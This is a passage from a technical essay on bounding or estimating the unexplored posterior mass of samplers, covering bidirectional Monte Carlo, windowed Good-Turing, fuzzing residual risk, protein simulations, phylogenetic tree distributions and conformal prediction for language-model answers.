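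For trees of up to five levels, the exact version finished in about 39 hours on data with 27,237 possible thresholds. On data sets with 174,581 and 1,540,012 thresholds, it exceeded 100 hours or 128 GB of memory. Approximate versions took one to four minutes on these two larger data sets. One fast version recovered at least 94.5% of the trees on average for every data set and penalty tested, but Heile and colleagues measured this against the best method that finished. Where the exact version did not finish, nobody knows how many trees the approximations missed.

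### Bidirectional Monte Carlo

*Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2015) gets an upper bound on Z by running a sampler in both directions between the prior and the posterior. This requires neither a cap on the likelihood nor a list of hypotheses. One sampler it uses is annealed importance sampling, which Fan and colleagues also used to go beyond their list.

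The forward run draws a hypothesis from the prior and moves it through a sequence of distributions in which the power on the likelihood rises from 0 to 1. At each stage, the algorithm divides the current hypothesis's weight under the next distribution by its weight under the present one. The product of these ratios is an estimate of Z that is correct on average, even if the run seldom reaches some modes. By Markov's inequality, a positive random quantity exceeds 20 times its average at most 5% of the time. So a twentieth of the estimate is a lower bound on Z with at least 95% confidence.

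The reverse run starts with an exact draw from the posterior and goes through the same sequence back to the prior. The product of the inverse ratios then averages 1/Z. Applying Markov's inequality to this product gives

Z ≤ 20 / (estimate of 1/Z)

again with at least 95% confidence. With no intermediate distributions, this is the harmonic mean estimator. The ten draws of the running example gave an average of 0.035, so Z is at most 571 and U at most 98%. A long sequence makes the estimates vary less, and the analyst can then use a factor closer to 1. For U this matters a great deal. A factor of 20 adds only 3 to the natural logarithm of Z, which hardly affects a comparison between models whose log evidence differs by hundreds, but it leaves the limit on U at 95% or more even if the estimate of 1/Z is exactly right.

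The upper limit on Z is valid only if the starting point is an exact draw from the posterior. For simulated data, the analyst can get one by drawing a hypothesis from the prior and then generating data from it. By Bayes' theorem, that hypothesis is an exact draw from the posterior given those data. For real data, the hypothesis that produced them is unknown, so getting an exact draw is the original sampling problem. If a chain confined to A, B and C supplies the starting points, the harmonic mean converges to 30. The supposed upper limit on Z is then 600, even if the hypotheses the chain never found have a total weight of a million.

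Grosse and colleagues therefore used simulated data to test existing estimators of Z on models for clustering, low-rank approximation and binary attributes. An analyst could also test estimates of U on simulated data that resemble the real data. The results apply to the real data only if the real posterior has a similar shape. It may have modes that the posteriors from simulated data lack, especially if no hypothesis in the space is true.

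### Where each method stops being feasible

The limits below combine proven growth rates with what particular programs have achieved, so faster computers will change some of them. But each extra variable at least doubles the work of computing exact totals, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle at most ten more variables.

| Method | What it provides | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Uncovered prior × one cap | Upper bound on U | A few hundred observations, if the cap is 1% too high for each |
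| Listing every weight in variable selection | Exact U | About 35 candidate predictors |
| Dynamic programming for Bayesian networks | Exact U | About 20 variables |
| Near-best networks (Liao and colleagues) | Cap on each missing weight | Up to 57 variables, but often cut off at 150,000 networks |
| Near-best trees with yes/no features (Arslan and colleagues) | Cap on each missing weight | Tested to five levels and a million trees |
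| Near-best trees with continuous features (Heile and colleagues) | Cap on each missing weight | Between 27,237 and 174,581 thresholds at five levels |
| Nested sampling with n live points | Estimate of Z | Modes that hold less than about 3/n of the current volume |
| Bidirectional Monte Carlo | Upper and lower bounds on Z | Real data of any size, unless an exact posterior draw is available |

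## Whether the draws come from the posterior

The bounds in the previous section hold wherever the found set came from. The estimates based on draws (Good–Turing, Braams's equation, and George and McCulloch's two runs) need more than that, since they assume that the sampler draws from the posterior. If it draws from some other distribution q instead, what they estimate is how much of q the draws have missed. An inequality connects this to the unexplored mass:

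U ≤ missing mass under q + total variation distance between q and the posterior

The probability that a hypothesis lies outside the found set is U under the posterior and the missing mass under q. By definition, these two numbers can't differ by more than the total variation distance between the posterior and q.

Further draws from the same q reduce the first term but not the second, which depends only on the sampler and the posterior.

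### A hypothesis that the sampler can't reach

Suppose we add a hypothesis D to the running example, in the case where the unfound hypotheses have a total weight of 1. D has a prior of 0.1 and a likelihood of 900, so its weight is 90. It lies in a separate mode that a sampler starting near A can't reach. The ten draws are the same as before, so everything an analyst can calculate from them is also the same.

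| | Without D | With D |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence Z | 10 | 100 |
| Good–Turing estimate of U | 10% | 10% |
| Braams's equation | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| George and McCulloch's two runs | 10% | 10% |
| True U | 10% | 91% |

The sampler's distribution q gives D no probability, while the posterior gives it 0.90, so the total variation distance between them is 0.90. The missing mass under q is 0.10. Good–Turing estimates this first term of the inequality correctly, but the second term, the total variation distance, is nine times as large.

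Ten independent draws from this posterior would all land on A, B or C with probability 0.09<sup>10</sup>, or about 1 in 29 billion. The Good–Turing theorems assume independent draws from the posterior, so this example doesn't contradict them.

The data are improbable only if D exists and the sampler can reach it, so this calculation can't rule D out. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% probability that there is a heavy mode like D, and a 50% probability that the sampler can't reach such a mode if it exists. The ten draws nearly eliminate the case of a heavy mode within reach. That leaves 5% for a heavy mode out of reach and 90% for no heavy mode, so the probability of a heavy mode falls from 10% to 5.3%. Another million draws from A's neighbourhood would leave it at 5.3%.

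George and McCulloch's method uses two runs, but the second doesn't check the first if both start in the same mode. If the second run starts in D's mode instead, it never lands on A or B. The estimated share of the posterior in the fixed set is then zero, so the estimate of Z is 8/0, which is undefined. The analyst can treat this as a warning, but gets it only by starting a run in a mode that the first run missed.

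A sampler can also have the wrong distribution and still explore well. Suppose another sampler draws only A, B, C and D, each equally often. Its total variation distance from the posterior is 0.66, because it draws A, B and C far too often. But it soon finds all four, which leaves only 1% of the posterior unexplored. The inequality gives an upper limit of 66%, which is correct but far too high. Because the analyst can compute the weight of anything found, visiting hypotheses in the wrong proportions does little harm to the search unless the sampler visits some regions hardly ever or not at all.

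### Missing mass when neighbouring draws are alike

Markov chains have a second problem, even if they can reach every mode. Good–Turing compares each draw with all the others, and consecutive draws are often the same hypothesis simply because the chain hasn't moved.

Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, illustrate this with a "sticky" chain, which at each step either stays where it is or jumps to a fresh draw from its target distribution. Suppose the target is uniform over a million hypotheses, and the chain stays put with probability 0.9. A run of 10,000 steps makes about 1,000 jumps and finds about 1,000 hypotheses, so the missing mass is 99.9%. A hypothesis is a singleton only if the chain jumps to it and leaves at the next step, which happens for about 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the draws. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is therefore about 1%. Pananjady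 and colleagues prove that the error doesn't vanish in longer runs if the number of hypotheses grows with the length of the run.

A Metropolis chain is sticky in this sense, since it repeats the current hypothesis whenever it rejects a proposal. Deleting immediate repeats wouldn't be enough, because a chain can also go back and forth between two neighbours for a long time. Neither neighbour is then a singleton, although the chain has in effect visited a single place.

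The Windowed Good–Turing estimator leaves out a window of draws instead of a single one. For each draw, it ignores all others fewer than τ steps away and checks whether the same hypothesis occurs in the rest of the run. The estimate is the share of draws for which it doesn't. With τ = 1 this is ordinary Good–Turing. The computation takes two passes through the run, because it requires only the positions where each hypothesis first and last occurs.

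Suppose the ten draws of the running example came in the order A, A, A, B, B, B, A, A, A, C. With τ = 3, the check ignores two draws on each side. C counts as new, as before. All three draws of B also count as new, because for each one the only other draws of B are among those ignored. The estimate is therefore 4/10 instead of 1/10. Three consecutive draws of B are little better than one draw as evidence that the chain keeps returning to B. If the order had been A, B, A, C, A, B, A, A, B, A, the estimate would still be 1/10.

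How wide the window has to be depends on the mixing time T. This is the number of steps after which the chain's distribution is within a total variation distance of 1/4 of its target, whatever the starting point. Pananjady and colleagues prove that with a window of about T × ln(n/T) steps, the mean squared error after n draws is at most a constant times

(T/n) × ln(n/T)

The number of hypotheses doesn't appear in this formula. Chandra and colleagues had already shown that no estimator can have a worst-case error below a constant times T/n, where T is the mixing time and n is the number of draws, so a better estimator could remove only the logarithm and improve the constant. A million draws from a chain with a mixing time of 100 are roughly as informative as 10,000 independent draws. If the run is shorter than the mixing time, no estimator works for every chain.

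In simulations with a chain that stayed put half the time, the error didn't shrink as the runs got longer with windows of 1 and 4, but it shrank steadily with a window of 8. The best window among powers of two grew from 4 for a chain that stayed put 10% of the time to 16 for 50% and 64 for 90%. In a test on passages from *A Tale of Two Cities*, with words as the species, all the windows did about equally well, including the single-draw window of Good–Turing, so dependence between draws doesn't always ruin the simpler method.

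### The unknown mixing time

Since an analyst seldom knows T, Pananjady and colleagues suggest a way to choose the window from the run itself. Their method computes the share of draws in the last third of the run whose hypotheses don't occur in the first third. It then takes the narrowest window for which the windowed estimate on the first third roughly agrees with that share. The method did well in the simulations, although very sticky chains needed long runs before it became accurate. They don't prove any guarantee for it.

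The method can detect stickiness inside a mode but not a mode that the chain has never entered. Suppose the chain moves quickly within each mode but has only a one-in-a-million chance per step of going from A's mode to D's. To keep the two modes in their correct proportions, the chance of going back must be about one in nine million per step. A run of 10,000 steps that starts near A has a 99% chance of never leaving A's mode. If it stays there, the first and last thirds of the run agree and a short window looks long enough, even though the mixing time is about 1.2 million steps, more than a hundred times the length of the run.

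Methods exist for estimating the mixing time of some types of chain, but applying one to this run would not solve the problem, because until the chain first crosses to D, its record is the same as that of a chain on a space without D.

The error bound also assumes, for convenience, that the first hypothesis of the run is a draw from the target distribution. In the example, nine out of ten runs started this way would begin in D's mode, and the main difficulty would disappear. Practitioners usually discard the early part of the run instead, which helps only if that part is long compared with the mixing time.

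### Samplers that adapt as they run

So far q has stayed fixed. Many search methods change q as they run, using what they have found to decide where to look next, and this causes another error. The best measurements of this error come from software testing. A fuzzer is a program that feeds randomly altered inputs to another program to try to make it crash. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats the inputs as draws and the pieces of code they run as species, and uses the Good–Turing estimator to estimate the probability that the next input will reach new code. This discovery probability is an upper limit on the probability that the next input will reveal a new bug. In one of the paper's examples, the estimate fell from 0.000007 after twelve hours to 0.0000008 after a day. A tester could use such estimates to decide when to stop.

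The type of fuzzer determines whether those figures can be trusted. A blackbox fuzzer always alters the same initial inputs, known as seeds, so the distribution of the inputs it generates stays the same. A greybox fuzzer adds every input that reaches new code to its seeds and later alters those inputs too. Liyanage (2021) explains in *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* that each new seed changes the distribution, so the probability of hitting a particular bug rises during the run.

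Suppose a fuzzer has made a million inputs and found nothing new for a long time, so it has no singletons. The next input reaches one new piece of code and becomes a seed. The fuzzer now spends half its time on this seed, and 1% of the altered versions reach more new code, so the discovery probability is now at least 0.005. The Good–Turing estimate is one singleton divided by a million inputs, or 0.000001. This is at least 5,000 times too low because nearly all of those inputs were made before the seed existed.

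Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing systematically and substantially underestimate the risk. A tester who relied on them might need a run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk. They proposed two corrections, a "reset" estimator and a "mean local" estimator, which combines separate estimates for the individual seeds. Liyanage reports that in the experiments, the mean local version of Good–Turing almost never fell below the true discovery probability.

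In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) tested both corrections on eight programs in 24-hour runs. They also tried a variant of the mean local estimator that counts all the pieces of code first reached by the same input as one discovery. The table gives the typical error for four of the programs.

| Program | Measured discovery probability | Reset estimator | Mean local estimator | Lee and Böhme's variant |
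|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sqlite3 | 0.096 | 180 times too low | 28 times too high | 2.3 times too high |
| Libxml2 | 0.019 | 100 times too low | 76 times too high | 15 times too high |
| Zlib | 0.0036 | 8,500 times too low | 600 times too high | 600 times too high |
| Libpcap | 0.020 | 195,000 times too low | 13 times too high | 11 times too high |

Across all eight programs, the reset estimator was too low by a factor of about 2,600 on average. The mean local estimator was too high by a factor of about 70, and the variant by a factor of about 33. Overestimating is safer, but an estimate of 0.2 for a probability of 0.004 doesn't help much in deciding when to stop. Lee and Böhme attribute part of the excess to new seeds that the fuzzer hasn't used yet, since each counts as having a discovery probability of 0.5.

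An adaptive search of a hypothesis space could make the estimated chance of a discovery too low or too high. If finding one good hypothesis leads the search into a new region, as with the fuzzer, old draws make the estimate too low. If the search instead keeps narrowing in on the best hypotheses found so far, its chance of finding anything new falls, and the singletons from its early, wider phase make the estimate too high.

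For a posterior sampler, the analyst can easily fix this by stopping the adaptation and then making a fresh set of independent test draws. If none of those draws finds anything new, the earlier limit of roughly 3 divided by the number of test draws applies to the frozen sampler's distribution. But this limits only the first term of the inequality. The fuzzing results also concern only that term, because a fuzzer has no target distribution to deviate from.

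### Samplers that learn the posterior

Unlike a Markov chain, which targets the posterior but gives dependent draws, a trained sampler gives independent draws from its own distribution q. Every result about Good–Turing therefore applies exactly to q, but how well it holds for the posterior depends on the distance between q and the posterior.

Bengio and colleagues make this distinction in their harm bounds, writing P for the true posterior over theories and q for a machine learning system's learned estimate of it. Their proofs concern P, but a working guardrail would have to use q. In the simplest case they mention, q puts all its probability on the single most probable theory. In the running example without D, such a q would produce A every time, so its missing mass after one draw would be zero, while U is 40%.

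Generative flow networks are trained samplers that build a hypothesis from parts, one choice at a time, for instance by deciding for each predictor in turn whether to include it. Training adjusts these choices until, ideally, the network produces each hypothesis with a probability proportional to its weight. Advocates claim that the network can generalise to modes it never visited in training, because it learns how the parts affect the weight and can apply this to new combinations.

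The claim is plausible when the parts' effects on a model's weight combine regularly. Suppose a model with neither of two predictors has a weight of 1, and adding either one alone triples it. A network trained on only these three models might well assign a weight of 9 to the model with both, and would then draw it 9/16 of the time. This guess is useful even if it is wrong, because the analyst computes the model's true weight as soon as the network first draws it.

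Separate modes exist because some combinations of predictors break the pattern that the others follow. Suppose a model with no predictors has a weight of 1 and each of ten predictors divides the weight by ten when added, except that the model with all ten has a weight of 90. That model holds 97% of the posterior. A network that has learned the pattern from the other models gives it a probability of about 1 in 26 billion, so a billion draws would miss it 96% of the time. The network's ability to generalise gives it no advantage over a Metropolis chain here, because the local evidence leads both away from the heavy model.

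Many trained samplers can also calculate the probability q(h) with which they produce a hypothesis h. This allows a check, because the ratio of weight to q(h) should equal Z for every hypothesis if q is the posterior. Suppose a trained sampler has learned the distribution of the confined sampler in the table at the start of this section, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 for A, B and C. The ratios 6/0.6, 2/0.2 and 1/0.1 all equal 10, although Z is 100. The check can reveal the problem if it is given a hypothesis from a source other than the sampler. If a colleague suggests D, the analyst can compute its weight of 90, see that q gives it almost no probability, and conclude that the training has failed.

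The training score also doesn't reveal what the sampler has missed when the network learns from its own draws. A common choice is to minimise the average of ln(q(h)/weight), whose lowest possible value is −ln Z. The sampler in this example reaches −ln 10, or −2.3, which would be the lowest possible value if D didn't exist. With D, the lowest possible value is −4.6, but nobody can know this without knowing Z.

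In 2025 experiments by Grenioux and colleagues, normalising flows lost a mode of the target, which is a reason to doubt that a trained network's draws come from the posterior. Those targets were continuous, with no parts to recombine, so the result is weaker evidence about flow networks on discrete hypotheses. It does show that a network fitted to a target may not cover all of it.

### What more runs and flatter targets can repair

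Chains can get stuck, so the standard precaution is to start many of them from widely scattered points. If just one run reaches D, the analyst knows D's weight and can see that A's mode is minor by comparison.

If a share b of starting points lead to D, then m independent runs all miss D with probability (1 − b)<sup>m</sup>. For example, in variable selection with 40 candidate predictors, the starting models might be picked at random, and a chain might end up at D if it starts within a certain number of changes of D.

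| Chain reaches D if it starts within | Share of all models | Runs needed for a 95% chance of finding D |
|---|---|---|
| 15 changes | 7.7% | 38 |
| 10 changes | 0.11% | 2,700 |
| 5 changes | 0.00007% | 4.3 million |

Twenty runs that all end in A's mode are decent evidence against another mode that attracts a quarter of the starting points, since twenty runs would miss it only 0.3% of the time. They are almost no evidence against a mode that attracts a thousandth of the starting points. Such a mode can still hold 90% of the posterior, because a mode's posterior probability does not determine how many starting points lead to it. Scattering the starting points more widely can even make the other mode harder to find, if most of the added region leads to A.

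Raising every weight to a power below 1 flattens the target, which makes the valleys between modes easier to cross. Suppose a trillion hypotheses with a weight of 10<sup>-15</sup> each lie between A's mode and D. A Metropolis chain at A accepts about one in 6 quadrillion proposed moves to them. With the weights raised to the power 1/4, it accepts about one in 8,800.

The chain can now leave A easily, but a trillion mediocre hypotheses together outweigh D by about 58 million to one in the flattened distribution. The chain will therefore rarely reach D unless D has neighbours of intermediate weight that lead towards it. Tempering methods use a series of powers between 0 and 1 so that a chain can follow such neighbours when they exist. If D has none, it is the hidden hypothesis of the impossibility argument, and no choice of powers will help the chain find it.

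Both precautions can reveal a failure and may also fix it, but they can't show that the total variation distance is small unless the analyst can argue that every mode with substantial posterior probability attracts at least a certain share of the starting points or has a slope leading up to it.

Simulated data allow a more direct test of the whole procedure, including the second term of the inequality. The analyst draws a hypothesis from the prior and simulates data from it, as in bidirectional Monte Carlo, then runs the sampler on the data and checks whether the hypothesis is in the found set. Given the simulated data, the hypothesis is an exact draw from the posterior, so the probability that it is absent from the found set is U. The share of absences over many simulated data sets is an unbiased estimate of the average U. A sampler that often gets stuck will fail this test even if its output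 looks stable.

If a hundred simulated data sets produce no absences, the average U is below 3%, with 95% confidence. But the sampler could still explore the posterior completely for 97% of data sets and miss 91% of it for the other 3%. To apply this bound to the real data, the analyst also has to assume that they resemble the simulated data.

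## How to count hypotheses when almost every draw is different

Estimates based on repeats need some hypotheses to turn up more than once. If a hypothesis contains a continuous quantity, this never happens. Suppose engineers want to infer the natural frequency of a footbridge, the rate at which it sways once something sets it moving. A sampler gives them ten values in hertz (cycles per second):

0.12, 0.31, 0.38, 1.14, 1.22, 1.27, 1.45, 2.23, 2.71, 5.60

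No value occurs twice, so all ten draws are singletons and the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen probability is 100%. This is correct, because any finite set of points has zero probability under a continuous posterior. Large discrete spaces can be nearly as bad. In George and McCulloch's noisy regression problem, about 3,200 draws contained 2,932 different models.

To get a useful answer, the engineers have to put similar values into one class and count classes instead.

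| Width of each class | Classes found | Singletons | Good–Turing estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 0.1 hertz | 8 | 6 | 60% |
| 1 hertz | 4 | 1 | 10% |
| 10 hertz | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Merging classes never raises the estimate, because a singleton that joins another found class stops being a singleton. The true missing mass falls as well, since one draw now accounts for every value in its class. So all four estimates can be about right, each for its own set of classes.

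A low estimate means only that the next draw will probably belong to a class already found. Suppose walkers would make the bridge sway dangerously if its frequency lies between 1.5 and 2 hertz. With classes 1 hertz wide, the class from 1 to 2 contains four draws and so looks well explored, even though none of them lies between 1.5 and 2.

Grouping also means that the analyst no longer has exact weights, because the weight of a class includes members that nobody has drawn. The analyst then has to estimate each class's weight before using Braams's equation.

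The engineers also have to fix the classes before they see the draws. Otherwise they could set the boundaries so that every draw shares a class with another, and get an estimate of zero from any sample. They can avoid boundaries by choosing a distance r and checking, for each draw, whether any other draw lies within r of it. By the usual leave-one-out argument, the share of draws with no other draw within r estimates the probability that a new draw will be further than r from all the earlier ones. In the example, this share is 50% for r = 0.1 and 10% for r = 1.

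### Molecular simulations

The fullest practical test of grouping draws comes from protein simulations. A molecular dynamics program calculates how a molecule's atoms move and saves a long series of snapshots, called frames. The atoms' positions are continuous, so no two frames are identical. Biologists want to know whether a longer simulation would reveal new shapes of the molecule.

In *On the application of Good-Turing statistics to quantify convergence of biomolecular simulations*, Koukos and Glykos (2013) measure the difference between two frames by the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), a kind of average distance between corresponding atoms after the two shapes are aligned as closely as possible. The unit is the ångström (Å), a ten-billionth of a metre.

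Neighbouring frames are alike because the atoms have had little time to move, so Koukos and Glykos first thin out the run:

1. Find the largest RMSD between any two successive frames.
2. Keep only every second frame and find the largest RMSD again, then do the same with every third frame, every fourth, and so on.
3. Plot these maxima against the spacing. They rise at first and then level off. Use the smallest spacing whose maximum is within the error of the plateau.

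They use the largest RMSD rather than the average because successive frames can also be alike when the shape is stable. For a 4.4-microsecond simulation of a small protein, using every second frame was enough. For the first 0.8 microseconds of the same run, saved at much shorter intervals, they had to use only about every thirtieth. If the maxima never level off, the program gives only a lower limit on how different the new shapes are likely to be, without any probabilities.

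A clustering algorithm then groups the remaining frames by similarity. The Good–Turing estimate at a given RMSD threshold is the number of single-member clusters divided by the number of frames. An estimate of 0.40 at a threshold of 1 Å means about 40% of new frames should differ by at least 1 Å from every frame so far. The theorems about Good–Turing don't strictly apply, because the method counts frames using clusters built from those same frames. Koukos and Glykos say the method's most basic problem is that it treats a cluster as repeated observations of one object.

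The program repeats the calculation for many thresholds, so users don't have to settle on one. It also identifies the threshold at which the estimate is 1/N, where N is the number of frames. If the simulation ran twice as long, about one of the N new frames should lie beyond this threshold, so the threshold is a forecast of how different the most different new shape will be.

Koukos and Glykos tested the forecast on CLN025, a peptide (a very short protein) that folded and unfolded more than 50 times in 5 microseconds. From the first half of the run, they predicted that the most different new shape would be 2.42 Å from anything seen before, give or take 0.08. The actual distance in the second half was 2.49 Å. The predicted probabilities at other thresholds also closely matched what happened.

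The method did much worse on a peptide derived from the protein LytA, which folded only twice in 5 microseconds, the second time incorrectly. Its predictions from the first 1.3 microseconds differed considerably from the rest of the run. It did give some warning by rating LytA as less well explored than CLN025. But its forecast was accurate for CLN025, where an analyst needed it least because the simulation had already been through its main shapes dozens of times.

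The plateau check may be as useful as the forecast. A simulation of a protein with 1,386 residues (the units of a protein chain) failed the check, even when Koukos and Glykos kept only one of the protein's six identical parts and left out the floppy loops. For that reduced version, the distance from the starting shape stayed almost flat throughout the run, which many researchers would take as a sign that the simulation had converged.

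A full table of distances between frames needs a lot of memory. In *Quantifying the uncertainty of molecular dynamics simulations*, Tsampazi and Glykos (2026) describe a variant that processes one retained frame at a time and stores only its largest RMSD from the others, which makes runs of up to 22 million frames manageable. They sort these values in descending order and assign probability 1/N to the first, 2/N to the second, and so on.

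As written, this recipe uses the distance from each frame to the *furthest* other frame, but the original question concerns the distance from a new frame to the *nearest* old one. Suppose a molecule has two stable shapes 10 Å apart and spends half its time in each. Every frame is then about 10 Å from the frame furthest from it, so the recipe puts the chance of a new shape 10 Å away at nearly 100%, although new frames would almost all resemble old ones. The published curves probably come from a different calculation. If the two frames furthest apart are separated by d, every frame is at least d/2 from one of them, so no frame's furthest distance can be less than half the largest. But the curve for CLN025 starts near 0.2 Å and continues beyond 1.2 Å. Nearest distances would fit such a curve and take equally little memory.

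Tsampazi and Glykos show close agreement with the older method for two simulations, but report that the agreement wasn't always as good across tens of others. For ROP, a protein simulated in its folded state, they forecast that doubling the run from 20 to 40 microseconds would produce no shape more than about 0.95 Å from those already seen. For FipWW, a small protein simulated while folding, the corresponding figure is 10.98 Å.

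In their comparison of CLN025 with another short peptide, 6NM2, which simulation is better explored depends on how large a difference in shape the analyst cares about. Below a threshold of about 1.2 Å, CLN025 has the lower probability of new shapes because it keeps returning to its folded form. Above 1.2 Å, it has the higher probability because it has spent little time in unfolded shapes.

The spacing between frames involves a similar choice. Tsampazi and Glykos call it the weakest step of their method, since a run with both fast and slow movements can have several plateaus. In one example, the maxima seem to level off at a spacing of about 110 frames and again at about 230. Their program uses the longer spacing, which is usually safer, but the result provides little information about small, fast changes such as the movement of a single residue.

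### Classes defined by where a search ends

The multistart method from optimisation can form classes without a threshold. It looks for the lowest point of a bumpy function by running a local search from each of many random starting points. Each search moves downhill to a local minimum, and all the starting points that lead to the same minimum form one class, called its region of attraction. For a posterior, the search goes uphill instead and ends at the peak of a mode, so a hundred different starting points may yield only three classes.

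Boender and Rinnooy Kan, in *Bayesian Stopping Rules for Multistart Global Optimization Methods*, worked out in 1985 what the repeats imply about undiscovered minima. Their prior treats every number of minima as equally likely and, for a given number, every division of the starting volume among them as equally likely. If n searches have found w different minima, the expected share of the starting volume that leads to undiscovered ones is

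w(w + 1) / (n(n − 1))

If ten searches find three minima, the estimated undiscovered share is 12/90, or 13%. The expected total number of minima is 5.4, and the probability that all of them have been found is 25%. If a hundred searches find the same three, the undiscovered share falls to 0.12% and the probability that all have been found rises to 89%. As in Braams's equation, how often each minimum turned up makes no difference. Counts of 6, 3 and 1 give the same 13% as counts of 4, 3 and 3, while Good–Turing gives 10% for the first set and zero for the second.

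Boender and Rinnooy Kan then weigh the effort of another search against the loss from missing minima, which they define in four ways. The loss can be a fixed penalty if any minimum is missing, or it can grow with the number of missing minima, the fraction missing, or the missing share of the starting volume. On seven standard test functions with between two and ten minima, the volume rule stopped first and the fixed-penalty rule stopped last. On the function with ten minima, only the fixed-penalty rule found a minimum that the others missed, and it then ran for twice as long as necessary.

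The formula measures starting volume, not posterior mass, and the two can differ greatly, as with the scattered starting points in the previous section. If a hundred searches all end at one peak, the formula gives an undiscovered share of 0.02%, even if a second peak attracts 0.1% of the starting points and its mode holds most of the posterior.

Boender and Rinnooy Kan discuss a refinement that reduces this gap. The program evaluates the function at all the random points but keeps only the best ones, so the shares are measured within the region where the function is good enough. If the program keeps the best tenth, and the second peak's whole region of attraction falls within that tenth, its share rises from 0.1% to 1%.

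They also point out that the starting points can come from any distribution, and the shares are then probabilities under that distribution. So an analyst with posterior draws can start an uphill search from each one and label the draw with the peak the search reaches. The undiscovered share is then posterior mass. But the searches only label the draws, so if the sampler is stuck in one mode, every draw will get the same label however many searches the analyst runs.

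### Probabilities for trees that nobody has sampled

The space of evolutionary trees that biologists infer from DNA is discrete but enormous. Twenty species allow about 8 × 10<sup>21</sup> trees that branch in two at every fork. Berling, Klawitter and colleagues (2025) note in *Accurate Bayesian phylogenetic point estimation using a tree distribution* that even for problems of moderate size, a sample of several thousand trees typically misses most of the trees whose posterior probability isn't negligible.

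Biologists can break trees into parts that repeat, instead of merging trees into classes. A clade is all the species descended from one ancestor. In a conditional clade distribution, the analyst counts how often the sampled trees split each clade in each possible way, then multiplies these frequencies to get the probability of a whole tree. According to *Bayesian Credible Sets for Phylogenetic Tree Topologies with Applications to Coverage Analysis* (2025), Höhna and Drummond introduced this method in 2012 and Larget refined it in 2013.

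Berling and colleagues give an example with five species, A to E, and seven draws. One tree, which occurs three times, first separates A, B and C from D and E, and then separates C from A and B. Two other trees occur twice each. One splits off E first and the other splits off D first, and both later separate A from B and C. No tree occurs exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is zero.

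The method based on parts gives a very different answer. Three of the seven draws begin by separating A, B and C from D and E, and four separate A from B and C. A tree that does both gets a probability of 3/7 × 4/7, or 12/49, which is higher than that of any sampled tree, although no draw has produced it. Two other unsampled combinations get 6/49 each, so the estimated missing mass is 24/49, or 49%.

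This assumes that the way a clade splits doesn't depend on the rest of the tree. The seven draws are some evidence against that. The three that separate C from A and B are also the only three that begin by separating D and E from the rest, and if the two splits were independent, such a perfect match would have a 1 in 35 chance. In a more detailed version of the model, the way a clade splits can also depend on its sister clade, the other half of the split that produced it. That version gives the unsampled trees in this example zero probability. The estimate of missing mass from the same seven draws is therefore either 49% or zero, depending on how the analyst assumes the parts combine.

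In real data, the assumption fails most clearly where the posterior has several modes. Whidden and Matsen (2015), in *Quantifying MCMC Exploration of Phylogenetic Tree Space*, found that the simpler model then systematically underestimates the probability of trees inside the alternative peaks and overestimates that of trees between them. One would expect this from a model that freely mixes parts of different peaks. *Generalizing Tree Probability Estimation via Bayesian Networks* (2018) also describes the assumption as often too strong for real data, and relaxes it with a network model in which splits can depend on each other.

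All the versions that Berling and colleagues compare give zero probability to trees with a clade that never occurred in the sample. An analyst can estimate the total posterior probability of these trees by leaving out one draw at a time, as before, and calculating the share of draws that contain a clade found in no other draw.

I think the method is more useful for finding missing hypotheses than for measuring their mass. It identifies particular trees, such as the one with predicted probability 12/49. The analyst can then compute their weights and add them to the found set, even if the predicted probabilities are poor. Computing a tree's weight takes some work because the likelihood is an average over possible branch lengths. Berling and colleagues mention that biologists have already used these distributions to guide an MCMC sampler's proposals.

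### Sets of answers from a language model

Hypotheses written in ordinary language pose the same difficulty, since two sentences can differ in every word and mean the same thing. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* addresses this for language models that answer one question many times. A language model compares the answers in pairs and groups those it labels equivalent into the same class. The aim is to produce a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, called the coverage.

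Sometimes the model hasn't produced the correct answer in any of its attempts. The set can therefore include a fallback label that stands for every answer not yet seen. A set with the fallback is certain to cover the truth but tells the user very little, so the method tries to include it as rarely as possible. It proceeds in three steps:

1. Keep asking the question until another attempt would reduce the missing mass by too little to be worth the cost. The estimated reduction is 2D/t<sup>2</sup>, where D is the number of classes drawn exactly twice in t attempts.
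2. Score each class by its estimated probability, and the fallback by the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass. The scores are arranged so that answers already seen enter the set before the fallback does.
3. Find the cut-off for these scores that gives the chosen coverage on questions whose correct answers are known, and apply it to new questions.

If all the answers differ, D and the estimated benefit of another attempt are both zero, even though the estimated missing mass is 100%. These estimates are compatible because, when the probability is spread over a huge number of answers, nearly all of it is missing and one more attempt uncovers almost none of it.

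The experimenters ran the tests with two older language models, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral 8x7B, on 250 questions about geometric shapes, 300 arithmetic problems and 250 questions about dates. They used half of each set to choose the cut-offs and the other half to test them, and averaged the results over 50 random splits. For comparison, they added the fallback label to two earlier methods, CLM and SCOPE-Gen.

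| Questions | Target coverage | Actual coverage | Sets with the fallback | With CLM | With SCOPE-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 60% | 61% | 7% | 40% | 38% |
| Arithmetic | 95% | 95% | 16% | 70% | 61% |
| Dates | 70% | 71% | 25% | 32% | 51% |

The coverage is close to the target in every case, but this isn't evidence that the Good–Turing estimates were accurate. The guarantee comes from choosing the cut-off using questions with known answers. If the estimates or the grouping are poor, the cut-off adjusts and more sets need the fallback. The guarantee holds only on average over questions similar to those used to choose the cut-off.

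An analyst with a posterior sampler has no real data sets whose true hypotheses are known, but could use simulated data to choose a cut-off at which the set contains either the true hypothesis or the fallback in 95% of cases. The earlier caveat about simulated data also applies.

### Grouping hypotheses by the harm they predict

For a guardrail of the kind Bengio and colleagues propose, a hypothesis matters because of the probability of harm it assigns to the action under review. Hypotheses in the same class should therefore assign similar probabilities of harm to that action. Missing a hypothesis then makes little difference if the sampler has drawn another from the same class, because both assign roughly the same probability of harm.

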